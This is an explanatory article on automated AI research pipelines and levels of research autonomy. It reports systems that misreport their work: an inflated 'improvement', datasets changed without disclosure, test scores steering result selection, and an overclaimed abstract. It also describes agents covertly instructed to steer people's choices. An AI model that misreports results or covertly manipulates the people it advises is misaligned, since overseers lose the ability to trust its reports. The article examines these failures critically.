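# AI-led research and human-verified research pipelines: why the boundary is drawn by verification, not pipeline length

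## How an AI research pipeline works and where its decisions fall

An AI research pipeline is software that joins several stages of research, such as forming ideas, running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, carries out most of each stage. Scientists have long used AI for single tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, and done the rest of the research themselves. Since 2024, several groups have built pipelines that run from a first idea to a finished paper. People disagree about when such a system leads the research and when it only carries out work that people must still check.

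The AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built with university researchers, produces complete papers when given a subfield of machine learning. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored 6.33 on average, above the usual acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepts about 70% of submissions. Nobody edited that paper, but people on the team chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 write-ups to arrive at it.

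Fujimura (2026) took most of that choosing away in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. The system consists of an ordinary coding agent, a long instruction document and two sets of detailed procedures. A person set the area in a sentence or two (societal problems that researchers can study with open data). The AI then wrote candidate questions, picked one and worked on it for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft. Fujimura reported all five runs in the series, and the logs record no research advice from people in any of them.

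Both systems go from idea to paper, so counting their stages doesn't distinguish them. Fujimura distinguishes three decisions: where to look, which question to ask, and which outputs to show. People took part in all three in the ICLR experiment, but decided only where to look in Fujimura's runs.

### What an agent does at each stage

*AutoResearch AI* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, May 2026), a survey of the field, divides research into five stages: reading the literature, forming hypotheses, experimenting, validating and reporting. An agent works at each stage. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, so that the result of one action feeds into the next.

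When reviewing the literature, the agent writes search queries, summarises the papers it finds and tracks what earlier work has established. The AI Scientist, for example, searches a database of papers and discards any idea that is too similar to published work.

The pipeline next turns that reading into hypotheses with a plan for testing them. The original version of The AI Scientist stores each idea with a title, a core hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. Fujimura's agent also had to reject weak candidates, such as questions whose answers followed from a definition or couldn't be checked against public data. It wrote 77 candidates over the five runs and took 33 to 72 minutes to settle on a question in each run.

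Experimentation is where the machinery becomes elaborate. The newer version of The AI Scientist searches a tree in which every node is one experiment:

1. A model writes a plan and the code to carry it out, and the system runs the code.
2. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, the system draws plots, and a second model that can read images criticises them. Misleading plots also earn the node a buggy mark.
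3. The system picks several nodes to extend in parallel. It tries to repair some of the buggy ones and refines the most promising of the rest, with a model ranking them by their metrics, their training behaviour and the quality of their plots.
4. The search passes through four phases: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change one component to see what it contributes. After each phase a model picks one node to seed the next, and the other lines of work fall away.

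Validation is an attempt to refute the result. An agent may repeat an experiment with different random seeds, compare the result with that of a simpler method or pass it to a critic, then keep, revise or reject it. The AI Scientist ends with an Automated Reviewer, which combines five model-written reviews into a verdict. On past ICLR papers it reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy that gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight) of 69%, against 66% for human committees in an earlier experiment at another conference. But it accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees. A prompt that favoured rejection in doubtful cases lowered the reviewer's rate to 18%, but it then rejected 41% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Somebody therefore has to decide how strict a pipeline's internal critic should be.

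The final stage, reporting, covers the text, figures, tables and references. Some systems add automatic checks here. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-step pipeline of the same name, in which a program compares the numbers in the draft with a log of experimental results. The program rejects the draft if a number in the results section has no match in the log.

### Branches and the decisions about them

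A *branch* is one line of work within a project that somebody could pursue, drop or extend. For example, the AI Scientist's successful workshop paper tested whether penalizing large jumps between a neural network's successive internal representations of its input would help the network solve arithmetic expressions it had not seen before. The paper reported that the penalty did not help. The penalty idea was one branch among the 25 ideas in the pool, and each attempt to test it was a smaller branch.

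*Branch selection* is choosing which branch to pursue, as when the team picked the penalty idea out of the pool. *Branch rejection* is dropping a branch that is weak or wrong. For example, the team's rules excluded any attempt whose code failed or whose design did not match the hypothesis. *Branch continuation* is deciding to advance a branch to the next step, as when the search ends its tuning phase and moves one version of the experiment on to the main tests.

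AutoResearchClaw names these decisions. After an experiment, the system can proceed if the evidence supports the hypothesis, or refine if the results are weak but the direction seems sound. It can also pivot, which means it abandons the approach, returns to forming hypotheses and records the failure as evidence.

A *consequential transition* is a point where a project moves on in a way that later work depends on. In the arithmetic project, one came when the pipeline accepted its generated data and began training on it. The program had drawn the training and test sets at random from the same source without checking for duplicates. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The pipeline had still gone on to tune, compare and write, although the overlap put every later accuracy figure in doubt because a network can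 do well on such a test partly by memorizing answers.

The step from results to writing is another such transition, and some designs include a check there. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a pipeline of six agents, one of which must judge whether the experiments have yielded enough insight to start a paper. This judgement went wrong when Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw without human input on a comparison of eight strategies for cross-validation, a way of estimating from limited data how well a model will perform on new cases. All eight strategies showed an identical bias of zero, which left nothing to compare, but the system wrote the paper anyway. Its check on numbers did not flag the zeros because they were real measurements. In a second run, a person asked the system to check whether the strategies produced different outcomes at all, and the pipeline then produced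 a usable, though exploratory, comparison.

In The AI Scientist, software and people split these decisions. Models chose which experiments to extend or prune within the search tree, while people selected among ideas, attempts and drafts. Some of this human filtering was cosmetic, dealing with broken references and page limits, but some of it checked whether the code ran properly and tested the stated idea. Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the pipeline would have produced the same three papers along with many others. The text of those three papers would have been the same, but a reader given all the papers would have had to make those checks before relying on any of them.

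### The AutoResearch levels

Tie and colleagues base their five-level scale on who makes such decisions. The prefix "AutoResearch" distinguishes its levels from those of other scales, which use the same labels for different things.

| Level | Who controls the workflow | Who executes | Who validates | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearch L0: human only | People | People | People | People |
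| AutoResearch L1: human-led, AI-assisted | People | People, with AI help on bounded tasks such as search and drafting | People | People |
| AutoResearch L2: human-verified, AI-executed | People set the agenda and decide which branches go on | AI, for substantial parts of the work | People | People |
| AutoResearch L3: AI-led, human-assisted | AI coordinates; people supervise and handle exceptions | AI | AI at ordinary steps; people where the work becomes uncertain | Shifts in part away from the people who would have checked each step |
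| AutoResearch L4: AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI | Institutions, through oversight and later audit |

The levels describe how a project divides its work and authority, and a higher level is not always better. The last column is the least settled. Tie and colleagues note that blame for a bad result could fall on users, model developers, platform providers, data curators or institutions, and that academic norms, which developed around human teams, offer little help in dividing it.

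The survey draws the disputed line between AutoResearch L2 and AutoResearch L3 according to whether the everyday running of the project and its decisions to select, reject or continue branches "still depend on routine human verification". If they do, the system stays at AutoResearch L2, however many stages its pipeline joins.

Human verification is routine if a person must check the work before the project can safely take its next normal step. AutoResearch L3 allows a supervisor to step in when something unusual happens, or an auditor to inspect the work a year later, because neither counts as routine verification.

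The word "depend" also needs care, because people can stop checking results that still need to be checked. Tie and colleagues therefore also require an AutoResearch L3 system to produce scientifically credible results. They place The AI Scientist at AutoResearch L2, as a pipeline whose output people must still verify.

Fujimura's system appeared after the survey and is harder to classify. No person checked its branches during the five runs, but a reviewing model from another developer checked the first drafts. The reviewing model could reproduce the reported numbers every time, and its main objections were to how the drafts interpreted them. In the last run, a control the agent had planned with scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data did, but the draft's abstract still claimed a gain. The agent withdrew that claim only after the review. Two other AI models then scored the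 final papers from the text alone, giving averages of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. Fujimura has shown that a pipeline can finish without human checks, but AI reviews that nobody has calibrated against human decisions cannot establish whether its findings would hold up without those checks.

The survey's rule is one of several proposals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades systems by how much humans intervene. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model, reserves its top level for AI that identifies research objectives itself. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by the role they play in a task.

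### Why the label matters

The label affects how far a reader should trust a result. At AutoResearch L2, a reader can expect that a person has judged the work valid before it counts as a finding. At AutoResearch L3, the system has to provide that assurance by supplying the evidence and rejecting its own weak results. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, treats the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust as the main constraint on autonomous science, ahead of model ability.

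It also affects credit, although "AI-led" can mean something different there. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that invited "AI-led" papers and required each to have an AI as first author, with substantial contributions to planning, execution and writing. Authors had to disclose how much the AI had done. The conference accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions. A paper could meet the conference's standard for "AI-led" work even if a human co-author had checked every step, which would put the project at AutoResearch L2.

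People use labels such as "AI-led" to judge how fast AI is taking over research. If a system only had to run from idea to paper to earn that label, AI-led research would have begun in 2024 with the first version of The AI Scientist. Under the AutoResearch rule, Tie and colleagues still found no mature example in May 2026.

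## Human-verified pipeline automation

*AutoResearch AI* defines AutoResearch L2 as the level at which AI carries out substantial parts of a research project, while people set the agenda, decide whether each branch should continue and judge whether the results are reliable enough to use. L2 differs from AutoResearch L1 in that the AI does work a researcher would otherwise have to do, such as writing and running code.

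### Three kinds of AutoResearch L2

This definition covers both a program that edits one file and one that writes a whole paper, so the survey divides the level into three kinds.

In *single-step execution* (L2-S), AI carries out a bounded, well-specified operation. One example is Aider, a coding assistant that edits files on request. Another is Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected a language model to search tools, code and laboratory equipment so it could run chemistry experiments.

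In *interactive workflow automation* (L2-I), AI works across several steps of a project while people steer it. In AI co-scientist, for instance, several agents propose hypotheses from the literature, and researchers respond to them as the work goes on.

In *pipeline automation under human verification* (L2-P), AI joins many stages into one long run, often from a first idea to a manuscript. A person may leave the system alone for hours but still has to judge whether the hypothesis was meaningful, the experiment valid and the paper usable.

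These kinds can overlap. The survey discusses Robin, a system that searches for new drug treatments, under both L2-I and L2-P. An L2-S tool can also become part of an L2-P pipeline. The first version of The AI Scientist, for example, used Aider to write code and papers. Combining Aider with other stages let the software run longer without human involvement, but someone still had to judge the papers.

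### The placement rule

The survey gives each system the lowest level consistent with the role it has demonstrated. An integrated pipeline stays at AutoResearch L2 as long as routine human verification is "structurally necessary", meaning the work cannot credibly move forward without it.

Under the rule, whoever claims the higher level must prove it. A record of credible results produced without routine checks could be enough, but a diagram with an AI agent at every stage is not. Suppose a pipeline writes 20 papers and its developers read all of them before releasing two. Even if all 20 were sound, the pipeline would still be L2-P, because nobody had shown that the reading was unnecessary.

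The rule can therefore underrate a good system whose developers are careful. It also stops developers from raising a system's level just by no longer checking it. For somebody deciding whether to rely on a paper, underrating the system usually does less harm than overrating it.

### The AI Scientist in 2024

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, presented what they called the first fully automated pipeline for producing machine-learning papers. People prepared each run by supplying a template: working code for a small experiment, such as training a language model on Shakespeare, along with plotting code and a blank paper in conference format. They also supplied one or two example ideas. The system then worked as follows:

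1. A language model proposed about 50 further ideas and discarded those that looked too close to published work.
2. Aider planned experiments for an idea and edited the template to run them. If the code crashed or ran too long, the system returned the error to Aider, which could try again up to four times.
3. After each experiment Aider took notes and planned the next one, for up to five rounds.
4. Aider wrote the paper section by section from the notes and plots. The system searched for references, cut repetition and corrected formatting errors.
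5. A second program, also built on a language model, reviewed the finished paper and scored it.

One set of runs concerned diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The system turned 51 ideas into 38 complete papers with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model, and completed 16 papers with GPT-4o. The automated reviewer gave the Sonnet papers an average score of 3.82. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 6 on the same scale. Across the whole project, papers cost about $10 to $15 each.

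The reviews could have guided the next batch of ideas, but the team generated ideas without waiting for them so that it could run more work in parallel. As a result, no finished paper influenced what the system studied next.

Lu and colleagues examined one of the diffusion papers in detail. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs, but a layer meant to enlarge the network's input failed to do so because the code used only part of the layer's output. The paper named the wrong graphics chips. It also described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. The method improved some results, though the team doubted the paper's explanation of why.

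The automated reviewer caught only some of these problems. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that finding the paper's real shortcomings took knowledge of the field, and suggested human feedback as the remedy. Although the pipeline had produced a complete paper, readers still needed an expert to determine which of its claims to believe.

### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the same system on their own topic, reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. They had expected to start with only a prompt, but they spent five hours on installation, about 15 hours writing a template, and another ten hours thinking up example ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results.

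The system generated ten ideas and the researchers supplied two. It labelled all 12 as novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, and four of those contained incorrect or invented numbers.

An experiment on e-fold cross-validation shows why working code was not enough. This technique saves computation by adjusting how many times a program splits the data and tests a model. The system planned to compare four settings but left that number at two throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The results made the technique look more accurate, although it can only save energy.

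The system's internal reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it missed the most serious errors and raised lesser complaints, such as the use of a single small dataset. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although conferences had accepted five of the ten. Because it rejects nearly everything, its recommendations don't show which papers are bad or which branch a project should keep.

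Beel and colleagues tested one topic, one dataset and one underlying model from May 2024, so their failure rates apply to an early system. They were impressed that each paper took about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work, excluding installation. They compared the papers' quality to that of work by an undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

### AI Scientist-v2

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a template. People give this version a topic, and it drafts proposals resembling paper abstracts, searching the literature as it drafts. It also writes its own experimental code and can download public datasets.

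The biggest change was the tree search, in which software picks the experiments to repair or extend. Software also decides when each of the four phases ends:

- The prototype phase ends when a basic version runs.
- The tuning phase ends when the training curves settle and the code works on at least two datasets.
- The main experiments and the ablations each continue until they exhaust their computing budget.

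At the end of a phase, the system repeats, with different random seeds, the experiment it will carry forward and reports the average and spread. Software therefore selects and continues branches within a run, but this does not establish that it does so well enough to count as leading the research.

None of these conditions tests whether the data can support the conclusion. An experiment with test examples in its training data can run without errors, stabilize and give similar results every time. The arithmetic project met these conditions throughout the search despite a 57% overlap between its training and test data.

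In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested how v2 chooses among results. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that it could not have been in the underlying models' training data. They gave the system's selection step five candidate results, ranked by performance on training and validation data, the data researchers use to develop a method. A sound procedure chooses by that performance and saves the test data for a final check, because choosing the result with the best test score inflates that score.

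The researchers next reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A sound procedure would have produced the same choices as before. AI Scientist-v2 instead picked the candidate with the worst training and validation performance almost half the time, because the model that ranks the candidates had access to their test scores.

Both v2 and a second pipeline, Agent Laboratory, also shrank datasets or created new ones without reporting this in their papers. To test whether a reader could detect such problems, Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor and gave it a balanced set of sound and flawed projects. It classified 53.7% correctly from the papers alone, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% when it also had the code and logs. They had planted some of the flaws, and the puzzle is artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to other research. But the fault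 in the selection step doesn't depend on the puzzle, because it comes from the information the ranking model receives.

### The 2025 workshop submission

The ICLR workshop that received v2's papers, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative or unexpected results. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, that people "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked three papers to submit.

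The technical report by Yamada and colleagues lists more human steps. The team took the theme from the workshop's website and had the system generate about 20 ideas. The team then changed the instructions to favour applied subjects, such as agriculture and public health, and had the system generate about 20 more. People chose three ideas from the two batches. The system ran each idea several times with different random seeds, and people read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

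The workshop received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some might come from AI, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers. The successful paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not score high enough for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

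The reviewers liked the paper's account of a negative result and asked for a clearer rationale and tests on other kinds of network. Besides the duplicated data, the team found that the paper's text contradicted one of its figures, and that a reported accuracy of 100% fell sharply on harder problems. The team judged the paper good enough for a workshop, but none of the three papers good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year.

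People had already discarded the weaker manuscripts, so one success in three doesn't measure how often the system produces an acceptable paper. Yamada and colleagues said they wanted to know whether v2 could get any paper through peer review, and were leaving the success rate for later work.

The journal version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. In it, the team wrote that it had "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage". The team also tested a range of underlying models, and papers produced with newer models received higher scores from the automated reviewer. Even with recent models, the average paper only approached the borderline for workshop acceptance.

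### Zochi and Carl

Two start-ups made similar claims in the spring of 2025. Autoscience submitted four papers by its system Carl to ICLR workshops, and reviewers accepted three. Undark (2026) describes those papers as having "varying levels of human input". According to AI News (2025), people gave Carl signals to "continue" or "stop" at certain points and corrected citations and formatting. Through these signals, people decided whether to continue or reject a branch, which are two of the decisions that separate AutoResearch L2 from L3.

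Carl later had a full-length paper accepted at an ICLR workshop. Autoscience said this one needed only minor human edits to citations and formatting (Buntz, 2025, *R&D World*).

Intology's system Zochi reached a more selective venue, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Dunn, one of Zochi's developers, calls the result the "first fully autonomous publication in a top scientific venue". Intology said people only helped prepare the manuscript, for instance by making figures and formatting citations. But according to Scientific American, people also verified the results before submission and communicated with the peer reviewers.

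According to Luo and colleagues, human experts must verify the output of both Carl and Zochi before the system moves from ideas to experiments, again before it moves from experiments to writing, and once more after the write-up.

| System | What people did before or during the research | What people did with the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | Wrote the code template and example ideas | Checked a selected paper's numbers, code and explanation |
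| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Set the theme, changed the instructions and chose three ideas | Compared manuscripts and chose which to submit |
| Carl (2025) | Gave "continue" or "stop" signals and verified the work between stages | Verified the output and corrected citations and formatting |
| Zochi (2025) | Verified the work between stages | Verified results, helped prepare the manuscript and communicated with peer reviewers |

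Luo and colleagues class both versions of The AI Scientist as fully automated, and Carl and Zochi as semi-automated. This fits how the software runs, since Carl and Zochi wait for human approval, whereas v2 can go from an idea to a manuscript by itself. But in the workshop experiment, v2's developers intervened at much the same points, between ideas and experiments and again before submission. For all three systems, reviewers saw only work that people had already approved.

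### What "fully automated" describes

The developers of The AI Scientist have a serious case for calling it autonomous. No person edited the code, results, figures or text of the three workshop papers. Yamada and colleagues call the human role "meta-selection", or choosing among the outputs of complete autonomous runs. They compare choosing ideas to deciding which experiments to fund, and choosing manuscripts to a professor deciding which students' papers are ready to submit. A professor who makes that decision has not done the students' research. They add that they could have avoided the final choice by sending every paper to peer review.

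This argument supports a claim about who produced the papers. The University of British Columbia's news release *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) goes further, saying that an AI scientist can carry out research from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans". That is true of a single run after somebody has set the topic, but it leaves out the people who chose which runs to start and which results to show.

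The AutoResearch levels depend on who establishes that the work is sound. *AutoResearch AI* puts The AI Scientist and its v2 at L2-P because people still have to assess whether their hypotheses are meaningful, their experiments valid, their results reproducible and their manuscripts usable. Likewise, a professor who has to read every draft to find the sound ones is verifying the students' work, even without changing a word. If the professor sent every draft to peer review instead, the reviewers would have to do that job.

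The developers' checks were probably necessary, rather than just cautious. The first version reported a worse result as an improvement, and v2's selection step favoured candidates for the wrong reason. The pipelines did not find these faults, so people had to.

Human verification did not catch every error in time, either. According to the *Nature* paper, the team selected papers partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea, but the successful paper still contained the duplicated data when it went to reviewers. L2-P identifies who is responsible for checking a result, but that person may still check it poorly.

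A system's placement also depends on what the scale measures. For example, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) assigns a high level to closed-loop systems, even without outside validation.

### What has followed

AI pipelines that produce a paper from end to end are no longer unusual. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) reports that by June 2026 an ordinary coding agent, given a few papers and a general outline of the research process, could produce a plausible submission within hours. Pipelines have also moved beyond experiments that run entirely on a computer. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms hypotheses, collects data from human participants and prepares the manuscript. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Autoscience has turned to business customers,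 with first uses in finance, manufacturing and fraud detection.

Some developers now build checks into the pipeline. Google Research's *Science One Framework* describes a system that retrieves every reference instead of letting a model recall it. In an audit, all of the system's references pointed to real papers, while as many as 21% of the references from competing systems were invented. The audit also checked whether reported scores were genuine and whether each paper's description matched its code. Papers from competing systems often described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained only a simple rule. Checks like these remove some of the work that people had to do for The AI Scientist. But a paper could pass all these checks and still rely on a test set that overlaps with the training data.

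## AI-led research coordination

A system moves from AutoResearch L2 to AutoResearch L3 when its results remain sound without people routinely checking its work. *AutoResearch AI* describes such a system as organising large portions of a project, from reading the literature to revising the report, "without requiring humans to inspect every consequential transition". People still supervise and handle exceptions.

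At AutoResearch L4, people are no longer structurally necessary for ordinary progress. The system also formulates research problems and decides how to follow them up.

One way to tell the levels apart is to imagine that all the people involved go on holiday. At L2, the project stops at the next approval or continues, producing results that nobody has good reason to trust. At L3, the AI makes sound progress until it meets a problem it can't handle. At L4, it handles most such problems and starts on a new question when it has finished. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications of all kinds, similarly distinguishes applications that need a user's confirmation to complete any task, those that work alone under normal conditions, and fully autonomous ones that also handle errors and unexpected events.

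The border between L3 and L4 is blurry in practice because unexpected events are common in research. A system that asked for help once a day could still be at L3 if it made dozens of sound decisions between requests. If it needed help with most of its decisions, it would be at L2.

### Control and credibility

A system must pass two tests to qualify as AutoResearch L3. The *control test* is whether AI makes the ordinary decisions to select, reject and continue branches. The *credibility test* is whether the results are sound without routine human checking.

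The survey evaluates autonomy and scientific quality separately. It assesses autonomy partly by "decision authority", which covers who frames the problem, chooses and rejects branches, and decides when to stop. It assesses scientific quality by novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance (whether a reader can trace a claim to its evidence). Ding and colleagues similarly argue that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment.

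*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes two ways of working that show how an arrangement can pass one test and fail another. When AI works as a "collaborator", a coding agent writes and runs the code, and the researcher reviews each output and assigns the next task. Even if every output were correct, the researcher would still be leading, so the arrangement would fail the control test.

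When AI works as a "research associate", the researcher supplies a plan and the agent runs one experiment after another without waiting for input. The longest such session lasted more than 20 hours. The agent has a good deal of control during these sessions, but Zimmer and colleagues warn that it may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, and that a high degree of certainty still requires the researcher to review the work rigorously. The arrangement therefore fails the credibility test and stays at AutoResearch L2.

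A system can pass the credibility test without being infallible, and the survey sets no maximum error rate. A reasonable reading is that the system must make few enough errors, and catch enough of them, for later steps to rely on earlier ones. Validity, reliability and provenance matter most here, because an invalid result damages whatever the project builds on it, while a sound but unimportant one wastes money. The evidence also has to cover everything the system produces, including work that people would normally discard.

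### Tree search within a single run

AI Scientist-v2 passes part of the control test, because its software chooses which experiments to repair, extend or drop. According to the survey, however, it searches only within a solution space fixed in advance. The system compares ways of testing a hypothesis but does not revise the hypothesis or the problem behind it when results are poor. It can therefore run a competent study of a weak idea without detecting that the idea is weak.

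Tree search improves research only if the system ranks branches by scientifically meaningful criteria. V2 controlled the search and let test scores influence its ranking, which made the results less credible.

Newer models are much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt was allowed 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and computing budget.

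The experts' baseline needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model completed seven of the eight tasks and refused the other.

Within these tasks, the model made the ordinary decisions about what to try, what the result meant and what to try next. Its final score came from test data it could not see, so the score was outside evidence that it had decided well. An AI auditor also checked for scores obtained by forbidden means, such as training on the validation data, and flagged none of Opus 5.5's official submissions.

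However, Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems, and they deliberately chose ones that gave quick feedback and were easy to verify. A whole research project has no hidden score for whether the question was worth asking or whether the explanation is right. Their results are good evidence that AI can lead the experimental part of a well-specified project, but they don't show whether it can recognise that the specification is wrong.

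### One project at three levels

Suppose an agricultural institute has a computer model that forecasts wheat yields well in most years but badly during droughts. The institute wants to know why. An AI system proposes five explanations, and each becomes a branch:

- The model lacks data on soil moisture.
- It has seen too few droughts.
- Some of its weather records are faulty.
- It is too small to capture the pattern.
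- It ignores irrigation, which farmers use more in dry years.

The table shows who makes the decisions at each level.

| Branch and what happens | AutoResearch L2 | AutoResearch L3 | AutoResearch L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture: adding satellite data reduces the error in every drought tested | A researcher selects the branch, checks the result and continues it | AI selects, checks and continues it | AI selects, checks and continues it |
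| More droughts: extra examples halve the error, but they include copies of the test data | A researcher selects the branch, finds the copies and rejects the result | AI selects the branch, finds the copies and rejects the result | AI selects the branch, finds the copies and rejects the result |
| Weather records: a search finds no faults | A researcher selects the branch, judges the search adequate and rejects the explanation | AI selects the branch, judges the search adequate and rejects the explanation | AI selects the branch, judges the search adequate and rejects the explanation |
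| Larger model: an improvement disappears when the experiment is repeated | A researcher selects the branch, asks for the repeat and rejects it | AI selects the branch, repeats the experiment and rejects it | AI selects the branch, repeats the experiment and rejects it |
| Irrigation: the necessary records are confidential | A researcher selects the branch, arranges access and decides whether to continue | AI selects the branch and asks for help; a person settles the privacy terms; AI continues | AI applies for access under the institute's standing rules, and looks for public data if the owner refuses |

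The AI does most of the work in all three columns. At L2 it may write all the code and draft every report, but a researcher reads the results of each branch before the project moves on. At L3 a person intervenes once, about the confidential records. A supervisor might also read a weekly summary, as long as the project doesn't depend on them to find mistakes in it.

L3 and L4 differ only in the irrigation branch and in what happens afterwards. An L3 system reports that soil moisture and irrigation explain most of the error, and the institute decides what to study next. An L4 system might go on to investigate whether the same problem affects maize.

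The copied test data show why it is not enough for the AI to control the branches. Suppose the AI misses the copies, concludes that extra drought examples solve the problem, and drops the soil-moisture branch because its improvement looks smaller. The AI has chosen which branches to continue and which to drop without help, but the institute has a worthless forecast. If mistakes like this are common, a person has to check each branch, and the project belongs at L2.

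### What people can do while AI leads

People can take part in a project by setting its goal, approving each step, handling exceptions, auditing samples of the work, or accepting the final result. Some of these roles leave AI in the lead.

People can set the goal at AutoResearch L3, and other scales also allow this at high levels of autonomy. The second-highest level in *ZGCM-1* is for AI that works independently within objectives set by people, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* has a level at which AI forms its own subsidiary questions inside a broad human-defined domain. But the amount of detail in the goal matters. In the arrangement that Zimmer and colleagues describe, the researcher's plan can include promising directions as well as approaches that have already failed. If a plan lists every branch and specifies when to drop it, the person who wrote it has made the branch decisions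 in advance.

An AI isn't leading a project if the project needs a person to approve each step. Liu and colleagues tested how much these approvals matter by running AutoResearchClaw on ten topics with different amounts of human involvement. Papers from fully automatic runs averaged 4.03 out of 10, compared with 5.19 when a person had to approve every stage. The average was 7.27 when people concentrated on six important points, including the hypothesis, the experimental design and the draft.

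Each average rests on only eight to ten papers, and people at the six points contributed ideas as well as checks. Even so, the gap suggests that the system still depended on regular human judgment, which would keep it at L2. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages added noise without information, so adding approvals does not always improve checking.

Approving a few very expensive or irreversible steps is different from directing the research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates doing and reviewing work from making decisions about it, and divides those decisions into setting the direction of research and authorising steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. A laboratory could let AI choose all its ordinary experiments and still require a director's signature before spending a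 million dollars on one. This approval works like exception handling, because the project rarely reaches a step that needs it.

The definition of L3 includes handling exceptions, which only works if the system recognises them. AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and consults a person when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold adapts so that the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher frequently overrules it and goes ahead alone where the researcher nearly always agrees.

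This saves time if the researcher agrees for good reasons. But a researcher who approves everything without much thought would train the system to stop asking. Uncertainty is also an imperfect signal, because a system can be confident and wrong. In the drought project, a halved error would look like a success, so the system might not pause.

AI can still lead research when humans audit a sample of its work, as long as the research can ordinarily continue without waiting for the audits. An institute might examine one project in 50 to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. If the institute finds so many errors that it has to examine the other 49 as well, the audits have become routine verification done late.

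An auditor needs to see more than the finished paper. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda, asks how people will know which paths an agent explored and which it left unexplored, intentionally or not. If an auditor of the drought project saw only the chosen explanation, they would not know that the AI had dropped soil moisture for a bad reason.

Sources disagree on whether research counts as AI-led when people decide whether to accept the final result. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI counts AI as "leading" a task even when people approve its outputs. The AutoResearch survey sets a stricter standard, under which an L3 system's intermediate and final outputs should both be credible without routine stepwise checking.

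A final decision can be compatible with L3 if it concerns something other than soundness. For example, an institute may decline to publish a sound paper because it is dull or reveals a trade secret. But sorting sound papers from unsound ones is routine verification, even if it happens only at the end of the project.

### Nominal and effective checks

If a researcher must approve every step but clicks "approve" without reading anything, their control of the project is only formal. The AI makes all the decisions, so the system passes the control test. But the approvals are not evidence of whether the results are sound. If the results are unsound, this is an L2 project that nobody is verifying. If they are sound, the system may deserve L3, but somebody would have to show this by other means.

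The researcher's check is *nominal* because the researcher would approve the work whatever it contained. An *effective* check would stop bad work. Pistillo and colleagues argue that formal approval by a person does not guarantee that a person made the decision. They cite economic research on organisations in which those in charge tend to ratify what their agents propose. They also report a trial in which AI agents, covertly instructed to favour one option, advised people on a choice. People chose that option 86% of the time.

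Experienced people who take a check seriously can also become worse at it when a machine helps. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid. Six is a small sample, and reading scans differs from judging research, but the result is a reason not to assume that a check works just because an expert performs it.

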